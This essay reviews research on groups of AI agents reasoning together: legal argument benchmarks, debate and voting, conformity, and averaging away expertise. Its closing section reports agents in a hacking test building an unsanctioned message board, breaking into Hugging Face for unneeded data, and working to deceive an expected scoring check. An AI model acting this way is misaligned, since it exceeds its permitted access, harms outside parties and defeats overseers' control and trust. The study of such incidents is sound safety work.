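Lawyers have an elaborate procedure for attacking a new argument, though they can't check it by playing it out, as chess players can with a new move. In a trial, two sides with opposed interests look for faults in each other's case. Their reasons go on the record, so a researcher can trace which argument answered which. The judge then has to explain the decision, even to the side that lost.

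Precedent also lets judges who never meet build on one another's work. In 1932 Britain's highest court had to decide whether May Donoghue could sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer in which she said she had found a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. Earlier judges had allowed similar claims in a few scattered situations. Lord Atkin argued that these rested on a single principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone their actions closely and directly affect. Later judges built much of the modern law of negligence on this idea. It comes close to standard 5 because Lord Atkin drew a new principle from existing cases.

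The same features make legal reasoning hard to score. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) point out in *CourtReasoner* that experts often disagree about disputes that reach litigation or appeal, and that both sides may have a defensible case. An agent that sides with the loser hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Exam questions have answer keys mostly because they ask about settled law. Demonstrability is therefore lowest in disputes where a new argument would matter most.

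### Claim, counterargument, rebuttal

HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, reduced part of legal argument to steps a computer could follow. It dealt with trade secret disputes and compared cases by their factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. Its arguments had three turns, or plies.

Suppose a bakery claims that a supermarket stole its secret bread recipe. There are two earlier cases: Alpha, which the owner of the secret won, and Beta, which the owner lost.

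| Factor | Favours | Bakery | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other side promised secrecy | Owner | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The owner took security measures | Owner | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The other side bribed an employee | Owner | | ✓ | |
| The owner revealed the secret in negotiations | Other side | ✓ | | ✓ |

The argument might go like this:

1. **Claim.** The bakery cites Alpha. There, too, the owner took security measures and had a promise of secrecy, and the owner won.
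2. **Counterargument.** The supermarket replies that Alpha involved a bribe and that the owner had not revealed the secret in negotiations. It cites Beta, where the owner had done so and lost.
3. **Rebuttal.** The bakery answers that nobody in Beta had promised secrecy, whereas the supermarket had.

Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, had GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and two smaller language models write arguments in this form. After an agent drafted each ply, a "factor analyst" checked that the factors mentioned in the draft appeared in the cases, and an "argument polisher" improved the text. The analyst could also stop the argument if the cases gave it no basis. This team invented fewer factors, used more of the relevant ones and was better at declining hopeless arguments than a single agent or two agents that simply took turns.

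The team made between 9 and 18 calls to a model for a full argument, while the basic single agent made one, so extra compute may explain part of the gain. The analyst's job was also easy, because it only had to compare a text with a list. The rules left little room for new arguments, because the analyst had to stop whenever the cases had no relevant factors in common, but Lord Atkin's principle came from cases that seemed to have little in common.

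### The doctrinal paradox

Courts with several judges have long faced a problem that also affects agents who vote. Suppose a builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it. Three judges reach these conclusions:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

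Two of the three judges find that a contract existed, and two find that it was breached. Together those findings would make the builder liable, yet two judges vote against liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this conflict, known as the doctrinal paradox, in which the majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. If the court follows the vote on liability, it can't tell the customer which part of the case failed.

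The choice of voting method also affects accuracy. Suppose the builder is liable, and each judge is right about each issue 80 per cent of the time, independently. A vote on liability gives the right result 70 per cent of the time, while separate votes on contract and breach give it 80 per cent of the time. If there was a contract but no breach, voting on liability is slightly more accurate, at 93 per cent compared with 91.

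Most groups of AI agents vote only on the final answer, which discards any agreement on the steps leading to it. If agents voted on each step, they could sometimes keep a correct chain of reasoning even if no majority accepted the whole chain. But they would first have to agree on what the steps were, and a vote can't reveal a step that everyone overlooked.

Suppose there is a third requirement, that the customer suffered a loss, and each judge rejects a different requirement while accepting the other two. Each judge would find the builder not liable, but each requirement would have a two-to-one majority. If the builder is in fact liable, voting issue by issue produces the correct answer, which no judge had reached. The group would beat a routing oracle, and so appear to meet standard 4, even though the judges had not exchanged any reasons.

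### 1,250 yes-or-no questions

*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of groups of agents with a single agent on legal questions. It used 250 yes-or-no questions from each of five sets: Swiss and international law exams, Japanese bar exams, US tax law, privacy policies, and a test of general logic. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and saw two similar questions with their answers before they began.

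A single agent that answered with a short explanation served as the baseline. The researchers compared it with three kinds of group:

- In the debate group, three agents answered, revised their answers twice after reading one another's, and then voted. This took nine calls to the model.
- In the three-ply group, a plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", the plaintiff replied and a judge decided. This took four calls.
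- In the "parrots" group, an agent called Alex defended an answer against four critics, all played by one model. One critic questioned assumptions, one attacked the arguments, one offered other interpretations and one checked the logic. Alex chose when to stop, after an average of 3.48 calls.

The four systems' average scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Debate scored highest on three of the question sets and the three-ply group on the other two. Each group's answers differed from the baseline's on roughly 7.5 to 10 per cent of the questions. On those questions, debate was right 51.9 per cent of the time, the three-ply group 47.0 per cent and the parrots 42.6 per cent.

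Over all 1,250 questions, debate gained four or five correct answers while using nine times as many calls. The three-ply group lost between five and eight, and the parrots lost between 14 and 19.

Steging and colleagues are more encouraged by the differences than by the scores. They suggest that groups can reason in ways the baseline can't, especially when a text has more than one reasonable interpretation. In one example, a privacy policy covered any information that indicates a device's geographical position, and the question was whether this included Wi-Fi location data. The baseline answered no because the policy didn't mention Wi-Fi. All three groups correctly answered yes. In the three-ply group, the plaintiff argued that the policy named GPS only as an example, and the judge agreed.

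The other two discussions were less impressive. Two of the three debaters discussed mobile phone numbers, which the policy clause didn't mention, perhaps because they had confused it with one of the worked examples. One of them still voted yes, so the correct verdict passed two to one partly because of an irrelevant argument. The parrots mostly argued about which answer the person who marked the test would have wanted. All three groups were scored as successes, but only the judge's group produced an argument that a lawyer could use.

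### New reasoning or noise?

Being right in half of the disagreements is weak evidence of new reasoning. When two systems answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each must be right in half of the cases where they differ, whether the differences come from legal insight or chance.

Running the baseline a second time would help to separate these explanations. If a model says yes to a question with probability *q*, two separate runs will give different answers with probability

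2*q*(1 − *q*).

If the model is certain about 80 per cent of the questions and guesses on the rest, two runs of the same single agent would differ on 10 per cent of the questions, and the second run would be right on half of those. Steging and colleagues found almost exactly this when they compared the groups with the baseline. If a second run differed from the first on 9 per cent of the questions, random variation between runs would be enough to explain the groups' different answers. If it differed on only 2 per cent, discussion would probably account for the remaining differences.

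The researchers acknowledge that noise may have influenced their results, and one of their smaller tests suggests how much. On the privacy questions, three agents who voted without reading each other's answers differed from the baseline on 8 of 250 questions and were right on 6 of those, a net gain of four correct answers. With two rounds of debate, they differed on 15 and were right on 11, a net gain of seven. The three additional correct answers are too few to credit to debate with any confidence.

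The study also reports that each group's decisions differed significantly from the baseline's on McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. This result is hard to explain for debate, because its changes were right about as often as they were wrong, and wrong "no" answers made up 82 per cent of its errors, the same share as for the baseline.

The three-ply group does show a consistent difference, because only 66 per cent of its errors were wrong "no" answers. But its plaintiff always argued for "yes" and spoke both first and last, which may have swayed the judge. Having the plaintiff argue for "no" on half of the questions would show whether the speaking order or the quality of the arguments caused the difference.

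Between them, the three group systems correctly answered every privacy question that the baseline got right and many that it got wrong. This is weak evidence that groups can go further than the baseline, because the groups had three attempts at each question and the baseline had one.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, report a better result for debate. They gave agents different expert personas and had them decide whether legal texts supported particular statements, as in the Japanese bar questions. The agents did up to 8 per cent better than strong single-agent baselines. Adding agents helped, but adding rounds of discussion made them reinforce one another's mistakes. Extra agents also help in a simple vote, so the gain from adding agents doesn't show that they benefited from discussing the law.

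### Dividing up a case and making new rules

*MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the division of legal work among AI agents, using 950 questions from 15 British data protection cases. The case documents averaged about 60 pages. One agent was meant to handle the facts, another the legal rules, a third the application of rules to facts, and a fourth common sense. A lead model then answered each question using passages retrieved from their work. In practice, the facts and rules "agents" were sections of the original document, so Jing and colleagues treated set-ups with only facts and rules as the baseline.

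They report that set-ups with an application or common-sense agent won 44 of the 60 top scores (the best two under each of 30 conditions). But five of the eight set-ups included one of these agents, so they would have won 37 or 38 by chance if all eight had been equally good. All five lead models got their highest scores with the same retrieval method, and four of them did best with that method when they had only facts, only rules, or just those two. The extra agents sometimes helped when the lead model had less text to work with. They wrote notes for the lead model and never argued with one another.

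*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) comes closer to a test of new legal ideas, because it has agents write laws. The simulation is based on a game in which players change the rules. Agents faced problems such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, they proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal. A winning proposal earned its author ten points.

The researchers compared groups of five copies of one model with a group of ten different open models. Agents in the mixed group voted for their own proposals between 3 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while copies of Llama 2 did so 87 per cent of the time. Group size explains a little of the difference, since an agent voting at random would choose itself 20 per cent of the time in a group of five and 10 per cent in a group of ten. Copies of one model mostly appealed to fairness and legality,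 while the mixed group drew on a wider range of principles and talked more about harm and accountability when the problem called for it.

Winning votes is a poor measure of a law's quality, though. In the mixed group, Llama 2 won 16 of 120 rounds, while its successor, Llama 3, won only one. Hota and Jokinen also did not test whether the proposals differed in substance or repeated similar solutions in other words. Lawyers could settle that by sorting the proposals by legal effect, which would also show whether the mixed groups found rules that the groups of copies had missed.

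### Arguing the losing side

*CourtReasoner* tests legal argument without an answer key. Han and colleagues gave agents the facts of real American cases and told them which side to support. Lawyers and paralegals then scored the arguments from 0 to 4 on whether the citations were relevant, whether the agent correctly stated the conditions of each cited rule, and whether the conclusions followed. The agents worked alone and could search the web.

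The strongest overall was a version of GPT-4o built for research:

| Average score | Side that won in court | Side that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant citations | 3.33 | 2.42 |
| Correct conditions | 2.96 | 2.17 |
| Valid argument | 3.08 | 2.25 |

The gap may exist because the winning side had the better case. The court's opinion was also online and may have been in the model's training data, although the agents weren't supposed to copy it. The losing side's sample may also be smaller than the 50 answers Han and colleagues report for each side, since its published percentages fit a set of 12. Asking human lawyers to argue both sides of the same cases would show how large a gap to expect.

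If models do argue the original side better, three-ply debates have a hidden weakness. When one model plays both lawyers, the judge hears from both sides, but the case is strong for the side the model finds easier to defend and weak for the other.

An older experiment shows another way simulated debate can fall short. *Tipping the Balance* (Triem, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, to discuss five appeals about medical privacy and related issues. When one copy of the model played all three judges, the first judge voted to uphold the lower court's decision about 85 per cent of the time, the second 26 per cent and the third 37 per cent. All three had the same facts, so the model seems to have voted largely according to whose turn it was, following the pattern of a debate more than the details of the case.

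When separate copies played the judges, they changed their minds at only 23 of 600 opportunities. Triem then replaced one copy with a "human judge" whose lines came from real court opinions. The remaining copies changed their minds at 43 of 400 opportunities, nearly three times the rate. They may have given more weight to people, but the court opinions may also have been better argued. There may also have been more disagreement to respond to, because Triem had the human judge support each outcome in half of the debates. Presenting the same opinions as the work of an AI would help separate these explanations. No live person took part, so nobody could answer the copies' objections.

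### AI in real courts

Some judges already use AI in their work, and *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) gives several examples. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment after checking it against what he knew. Kevin Newsom, an American appeal judge, has consulted language models about the meaning of disputed words. German courts use systems that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments.

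In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews. The association could learn more about the quality of the AI's reasoning by having other arbitrators decide some of the same disputes without seeing the draft. AI juries have so far appeared only in demonstrations. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. One trial can't show how reliable such a jury is, and three models trained on much of the same text may offer less variety than twelve human jurors.

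Avery's main worry is whether law made by AI can have the same legitimacy as law made by people, even if the AI reasons perfectly. One argument for doubting this is that people expect more from a hearing than a correct result. Someone who contests a fine expects another person to listen, respond to what they said and take responsibility for the decision. Another is that a judge must be able to treat reasons as their own and accept criticism or blame for acting on them, and that an AI can't do this even if it can write a judgment.

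Avery also tested how people react to AI's role in a ruling. All participants read the same text about the use of a public park, but he told some that the court had worked alone, others that AI had done the research, and others that AI had also drafted the opinion. Participants saw less moral authority in the ruling when told that AI had done the research, and less still when told that it had also drafted the opinion. The difference must have come from what they believed about the ruling's author, since the text was identical. A similar experiment with legislation had similar results.

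A defender of AI judging could reply that these ratings show how people feel about AI now, which may change with experience, and don't settle whether a decision deserves respect. People might trust a confident human judge who is often wrong more than an accurate machine. Legal authority may come mainly from a proper procedure, such as a judge reading and signing the decision or the parties agreeing in advance to accept the arbitrator. For someone who would otherwise wait two years for a hearing, a quick AI decision with a right of appeal to a person might be fairer. Avery accepts that the evidence comes from a few surveys, but points out that using AI for research lowered the ratings even when human judges kept control.

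The objection applies much more to deciding a case than to thinking of an argument. Judges already adopt arguments from lawyers, law clerks and academics, and take responsibility for them. A group of AIs that found a new legal principle could contribute in the same way, as long as the judge understood the argument well enough to defend it.

### A better test

The most direct way to test whether groups produce new legal arguments is to have lawyers grade the arguments without knowing where they came from. Researchers could start with 50 undecided appeals, so that no agent could find the ruling online. For each appeal, they would collect arguments for both sides from a single agent, a group of copies, a group of different models and a team of human lawyers. The AI systems would have the same computing budget, and everyone would have the same documents and page limit.

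Two lawyers would then grade each argument for soundness and novelty separately. A sound argument cites real cases correctly, and its conclusion follows from them. To judge novelty, the lawyers would compare the argument with the briefs already filed and with standard legal textbooks. The researchers would also run the single agent 30 times on each appeal. If a group produced a sound argument that appeared in none of those runs, that would be much stronger evidence of new reasoning than another correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

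Human grading would be affordable, though not cheap. In Han and colleagues' study, lawyers and paralegals spent about 300 hours on 292 examples, for at least $40 to $50 an hour. At that rate, grading 200 sets of arguments twice each would cost roughly $16,000 to $20,000. AI graders would be cheaper, but they aren't a safe substitute yet. When five models from 2024 and 2025 graded the validity of GPT-4o's arguments for the winning side, their scores correlated with the human scores at between 0 and 0.29.

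The lawyers might also mistake an unfamiliar argument for an unsound one, so the researchers should publish where the lawyers' grades differed as well as the averages. Judges were also divided in the case where Lord Atkin set out his principle, and May Donoghue won her appeal by three votes to two.

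## How do groups of AI agents come to agree on wrong answers?

AI agents in a minority often change their answers even when they were right, whereas the two judges who disagreed with Lord Atkin kept their votes and published their reasons. Groups of agents also go wrong when they average an expert's view with everyone else's, or when every member starts with the same idea. Agreement among agents that have read one another's answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The most reliable remedy so far, at least for small models, is to let each agent answer and check its own work without seeing anyone else's.

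### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents follow a majority when they have no reason to. Groups of up to 1,000 agents started evenly split between two meaningless options, *k* and *z*. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and nobody told them to agree.

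If *N*₊ agents choose *k* and *N*₋ choose *z*, the group's lean is

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*,

so a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chose *k* was close to

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers call *β* the "majority force". For a 60–40 split, it works out like this:

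| Majority force *β* | Chance that an agent joins the 60% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3.75 | 82% |

At *β* = 1, a 60 per cent majority attracts about 60 per cent of new choices, so it stays about the same size. At lower values of *β*, majorities tend to shrink. At *β* = 3.75, which fits the results for GPT-4 Turbo, a 60 per cent majority attracts 82 per cent of new choices, and an 82 per cent majority attracts 99 per cent.

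All the agents in a group will agree within a reasonable time only if *β* exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, *β* also fell as the group grew, so groups stopped reaching agreement above a certain size. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

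Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment had no correct answer, no reward and no agent that knew more than another. The agents didn't give reasons either. Following the majority is sensible when agreement is all that matters, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. So the study shows that 1,000 agents can agree unanimously on something none of them has evidence about, but it doesn't show that they would ignore evidence they did have. De Marzo told Öz that groups of individually aligned agents can become "collectively misaligned" through conformity alone. That may be true, but this experiment could not show it, because neither option was worse than the other.

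Following a majority can also be a good way to find the truth. Suppose an agent with no view of its own reads 50 other agents' answers to a yes-or-no question, each independently right 60 per cent of the time. If they split 30 to 20, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. But if most of the 50 agents had copied the first few answers they saw, the same split would contain little more information than those few. Collecting every agent's answer before any discussion avoids this problem.

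### Giving up correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested agents on questions with correct answers. Three agents debated each question for two rounds and then voted. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. These are the results of a vote before and after the discussion for four of the ten teams:

| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
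|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-minis | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Discussion lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons across ten teams and three tests. Many of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance, but all ten teams scored lower on the common-sense test after discussion.

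Agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the other two agents agreed with it. Some of this switching is reasonable, since an agent that disagrees with two others is often wrong.

Counts of changed answers can also mislead, because a group that starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose. *The Cost of Consensus* reports separate rates for debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on hard exam questions. Agents with a correct answer abandoned it 12.9 per cent of the time, and agents with a wrong answer corrected it 18.9 per cent of the time. Despite the higher correction rate, the group gained almost nothing, because about 60 per cent of the answers were correct. For every 100 agents, roughly eight abandoned a correct answer and eight corrected a wrong one.

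The study compared debate with two other ways of revising an answer. In one, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the other, it read other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. These are the final votes:

| Model and test | Debate | Own answer only | Reasoning about other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
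| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Agents that worked alone did better than debaters in every row, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Qwen did better at arithmetic after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading about the problem it was solving. Those solutions may have included useful methods, but the result still reflects poorly on debate.

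In the arithmetic debates, Ministral agents abandoned 70 per cent of their correct answers, but some of this apparent conformity was probably agents running out of space. They had only 350 tokens per answer, and reading other agents' reasoning made them write more. When the researchers tried the same limit on exam questions, 82.2 per cent of Ministral's answers were unusable. With 1,024 tokens, its agents abandoned only 14.8 per cent of their correct answers.

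With the larger limit, though, Ministral agents gave the previous round's most popular answer 80.5 per cent of the time. Qwen agents did so 85.5 per cent of the time on the same questions, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 95.4 per cent of the time in a preliminary test. These figures overstate conformity because agents can also reach a popular answer when the reasons for it are good.

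Researchers have tried several remedies besides working alone:

- **Warnings.** The debate instructions in *The Cost of Consensus* told agents that the others might be wrong. The agents still converged.
- **Rewards for being right.** Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This didn't reduce harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. An agent that thinks the majority is probably right will join it to earn the point.
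- **Fewer voices.** When Qwen agents read two other answers instead of nine, the share adopting the majority's answer in arithmetic fell only from 73.4 to 69.4 per cent.
- **Confidence.** Giving more weight to confident agents would not have helped much. In the arithmetic debates, agents with correct answers were only 2 to 7 points more confident than agents with wrong ones. Ministral agents reported 98 per cent confidence on average and were right 14 per cent of the time.

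Protecting dissent has been tested less. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of debates between two or three agents, attributes the collapse of disagreement to agents giving in too readily, and proposes ways to design debates that keep constructive dissent. A devil's advocate is a crude way to do this, because an agent told to object will attack correct answers as well as incorrect ones. The debate method with an angel and a devil never clearly beat a single chain of thought.

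A better rule might be for agents to change an answer only in response to evidence, as Park and colleagues' teams did with their score board. Where there is no score, a designer could require agents to find the faulty step in their own reasoning before they switch. A useful experiment would compare that rule with ordinary debate and count how many correct and incorrect answers agents keep under each.

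### Averaging away expertise

An agent can keep its correct view and still have little influence on the group's decision. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, a classic exercise for human groups. One agent received NASA's reasoning about every item. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini and discussed the ranking for four rounds.

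In one discussion, the others wanted to move a portable heater up to 7th place. The expert objected that the crew would land on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent said these were valid points and proposed 8th place as a compromise. NASA ranks the heater 13th.

AI teams that didn't know who the expert was had 79 per cent more error than the expert alone. Telling them made no real difference (82 per cent more error), so their difficulty was mainly in using the expert's knowledge. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is. Compromise was associated with worse results on two of the three exercises and deference to the expert with better ones, although these are only correlations.

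Larger teams made the problem worse. Suppose an expert ranks an item 13th, everyone else ranks it 5th, and the team takes the average. A team of two puts it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th.

Averaging also limits the damage a hostile member can do, because it reduces the influence of saboteurs and experts alike. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell. A team that deferred to experts would use their knowledge better but might be easier to fool. The researchers did not test a saboteur who claimed to be the expert.

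Teams did better on standard AI benchmarks than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that they fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member even when they knew who the expert was. In the paper's results table, however, those figures are for teams that did not know, and they measure the distance to the routing oracle.

| Percentage correct | Not told the expert | Told the expert | Best single agent | Routing oracle |
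|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Telling teams which agent was the expert helped. These teams beat the best single agent on four of the five tests, though they fell about 4 to 24 per cent short of the oracle. However, the researchers used the answer key to identify the expert on each question, which no real team can do. Without that help, no team beat its best member.

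### Splitting into rival camps

A group can also fail by splitting between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this at Harvard and NTT Research with a simple experiment. A program hides the flag of one of 28 countries and shows each agent a fragment a sixteenth of its size. In the main version, one agent at a time tells another which country it suspects and why. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.

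The researchers ran about 40 games with GPT-4o at each group size. The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. The ranges below show how the outcomes vary depending on how agreement and a split are defined. Other games ended with more scattered opinions.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
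| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The evidence each agent holds helps explain this. When the flag is French, a red and white fragment could also come from Peru's flag, while a blue one rules Peru out. Perhaps nobody in a small group has seen blue, whereas somebody in a larger group probably has, but the larger group may also include agents whose fragments look convincingly Peruvian. In Pavlova and Tanaka's model, agents with a seemingly decisive fragment refuse to change their minds, and the rest copy what they hear.

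Suppose 20 per cent of fragments clearly indicate the right country and 5 per cent seem to indicate a rival. The chance that a group contains at least one of each is:

| Agents | Clear evidence for the right country | Apparent evidence for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 96% |

A group of 16 is nearly certain to include someone with good evidence and has a fair chance of including nobody with misleading evidence. A group of 64 almost always includes both, so neither side can persuade everyone. This explains the splits better than the peak in accuracy at 16 agents. In the researchers' model, the average share of correct agents doesn't peak if the mix of evidence stays the same. The model produced a peak, at 32 agents, only when they used the evidence measured in the actual games, so the best group size may depend on which flags and fragments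 came up.

A split among agents is often safer than a unanimous mistake, because some agents still have the right answer and anyone who looks at the result can see that it needs checking.

Encouraging agents to listen to one another helped in this game. When eight agents could see everyone's current guess, telling them to treat other guesses as strong evidence, rather than rely on their own fragment, raised the average share of correct answers from 54 to 81 per cent. When agents spoke in pairs, they did best if they gave others' messages somewhat more weight than their own fragment, and worse if they gave those messages even more weight. Each agent in this game knows something the others don't, which is mostly not true of ten copies of a model answering the same exam question. How much agents should conform therefore depends on how much separate evidence the others have.

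Agents also need to keep relying on their own evidence when it is strong. The researchers filled individual agents' memories with messages naming a wrong country. When an agent's fragment fitted only one country, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept that answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it as the false messages accumulated. A rule that agents should change their minds only on evidence would do little to help if a model treats repetition as evidence.

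In the eight-agent version, mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams using only one of the models. Individually, the two models were right about equally often but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted its fragment, while GPT-5.4 was more likely to consider other countries when its fragment was ambiguous.

Giving some agents better evidence helped too, but less in larger groups. Replacing an eighth of the fragments with informative ones raised the share of correct answers by 40 percentage points with eight agents and by about 17 with 128. The benefit also depended on how early the recipient's messages spread. In one game with eight agents, giving the informative fragment to an agent whose messages spread early raised the share of correct answers from 25 to 100 per cent. Giving it to another agent, which had started with the same view of the flag, added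 only 13 points.

### Starting with the same idea

Sometimes AI agents already agree before they consult each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as the highest possible score. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers.

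The comparison with unrelated answers makes the effect look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are both short and on the same topic. The effect is still real, because the pairs of answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

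Sorting the metaphors by content gives a clearer result. Time was compared to a river in 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 of the original study's models and 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models. The models may be repeating a human habit, since people have made this comparison since antiquity, but nobody has collected a matching set of human answers.

Agents that choose the same popular metaphor aren't wrong, but converging this way could hurt research. If nine out of ten agents start with the same approach to a problem and it fails, the group has few other approaches to discuss, even if the agents run on different models.

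Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety, but 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p had never been shown to increase variety, and tried changing the request instead. They told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and do something else. The most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could be due to chance. The share of answers they couldn't classify also roughly doubled, and the study didn't test whether the more unusual answers were good.

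## What dangers come with many AI agents reasoning together, and what could contain them?

When AI agents reason together, one agent's discovery, mistake or excuse for breaking a rule can quickly spread to hundreds of others. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information they didn't need. Weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents passing messages to one another and let the work continue.

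### The message board

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did instead. The three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

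Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness couldn't reveal the flag. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these found that a shared service for installing software could also carry messages, and asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

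The agents soon took on different roles. A newcomer with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger computing budget, asked for the founder's notes and took over its work. While active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

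The agents also developed rules. They could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or "VETO" to block a plan. When one agent stopped responding while in charge of a shared file, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate. Other agents followed the rules only in form. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, then went ahead.

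### A shared mistake

Much of this effort came from the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They had read the published description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness, and they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected.

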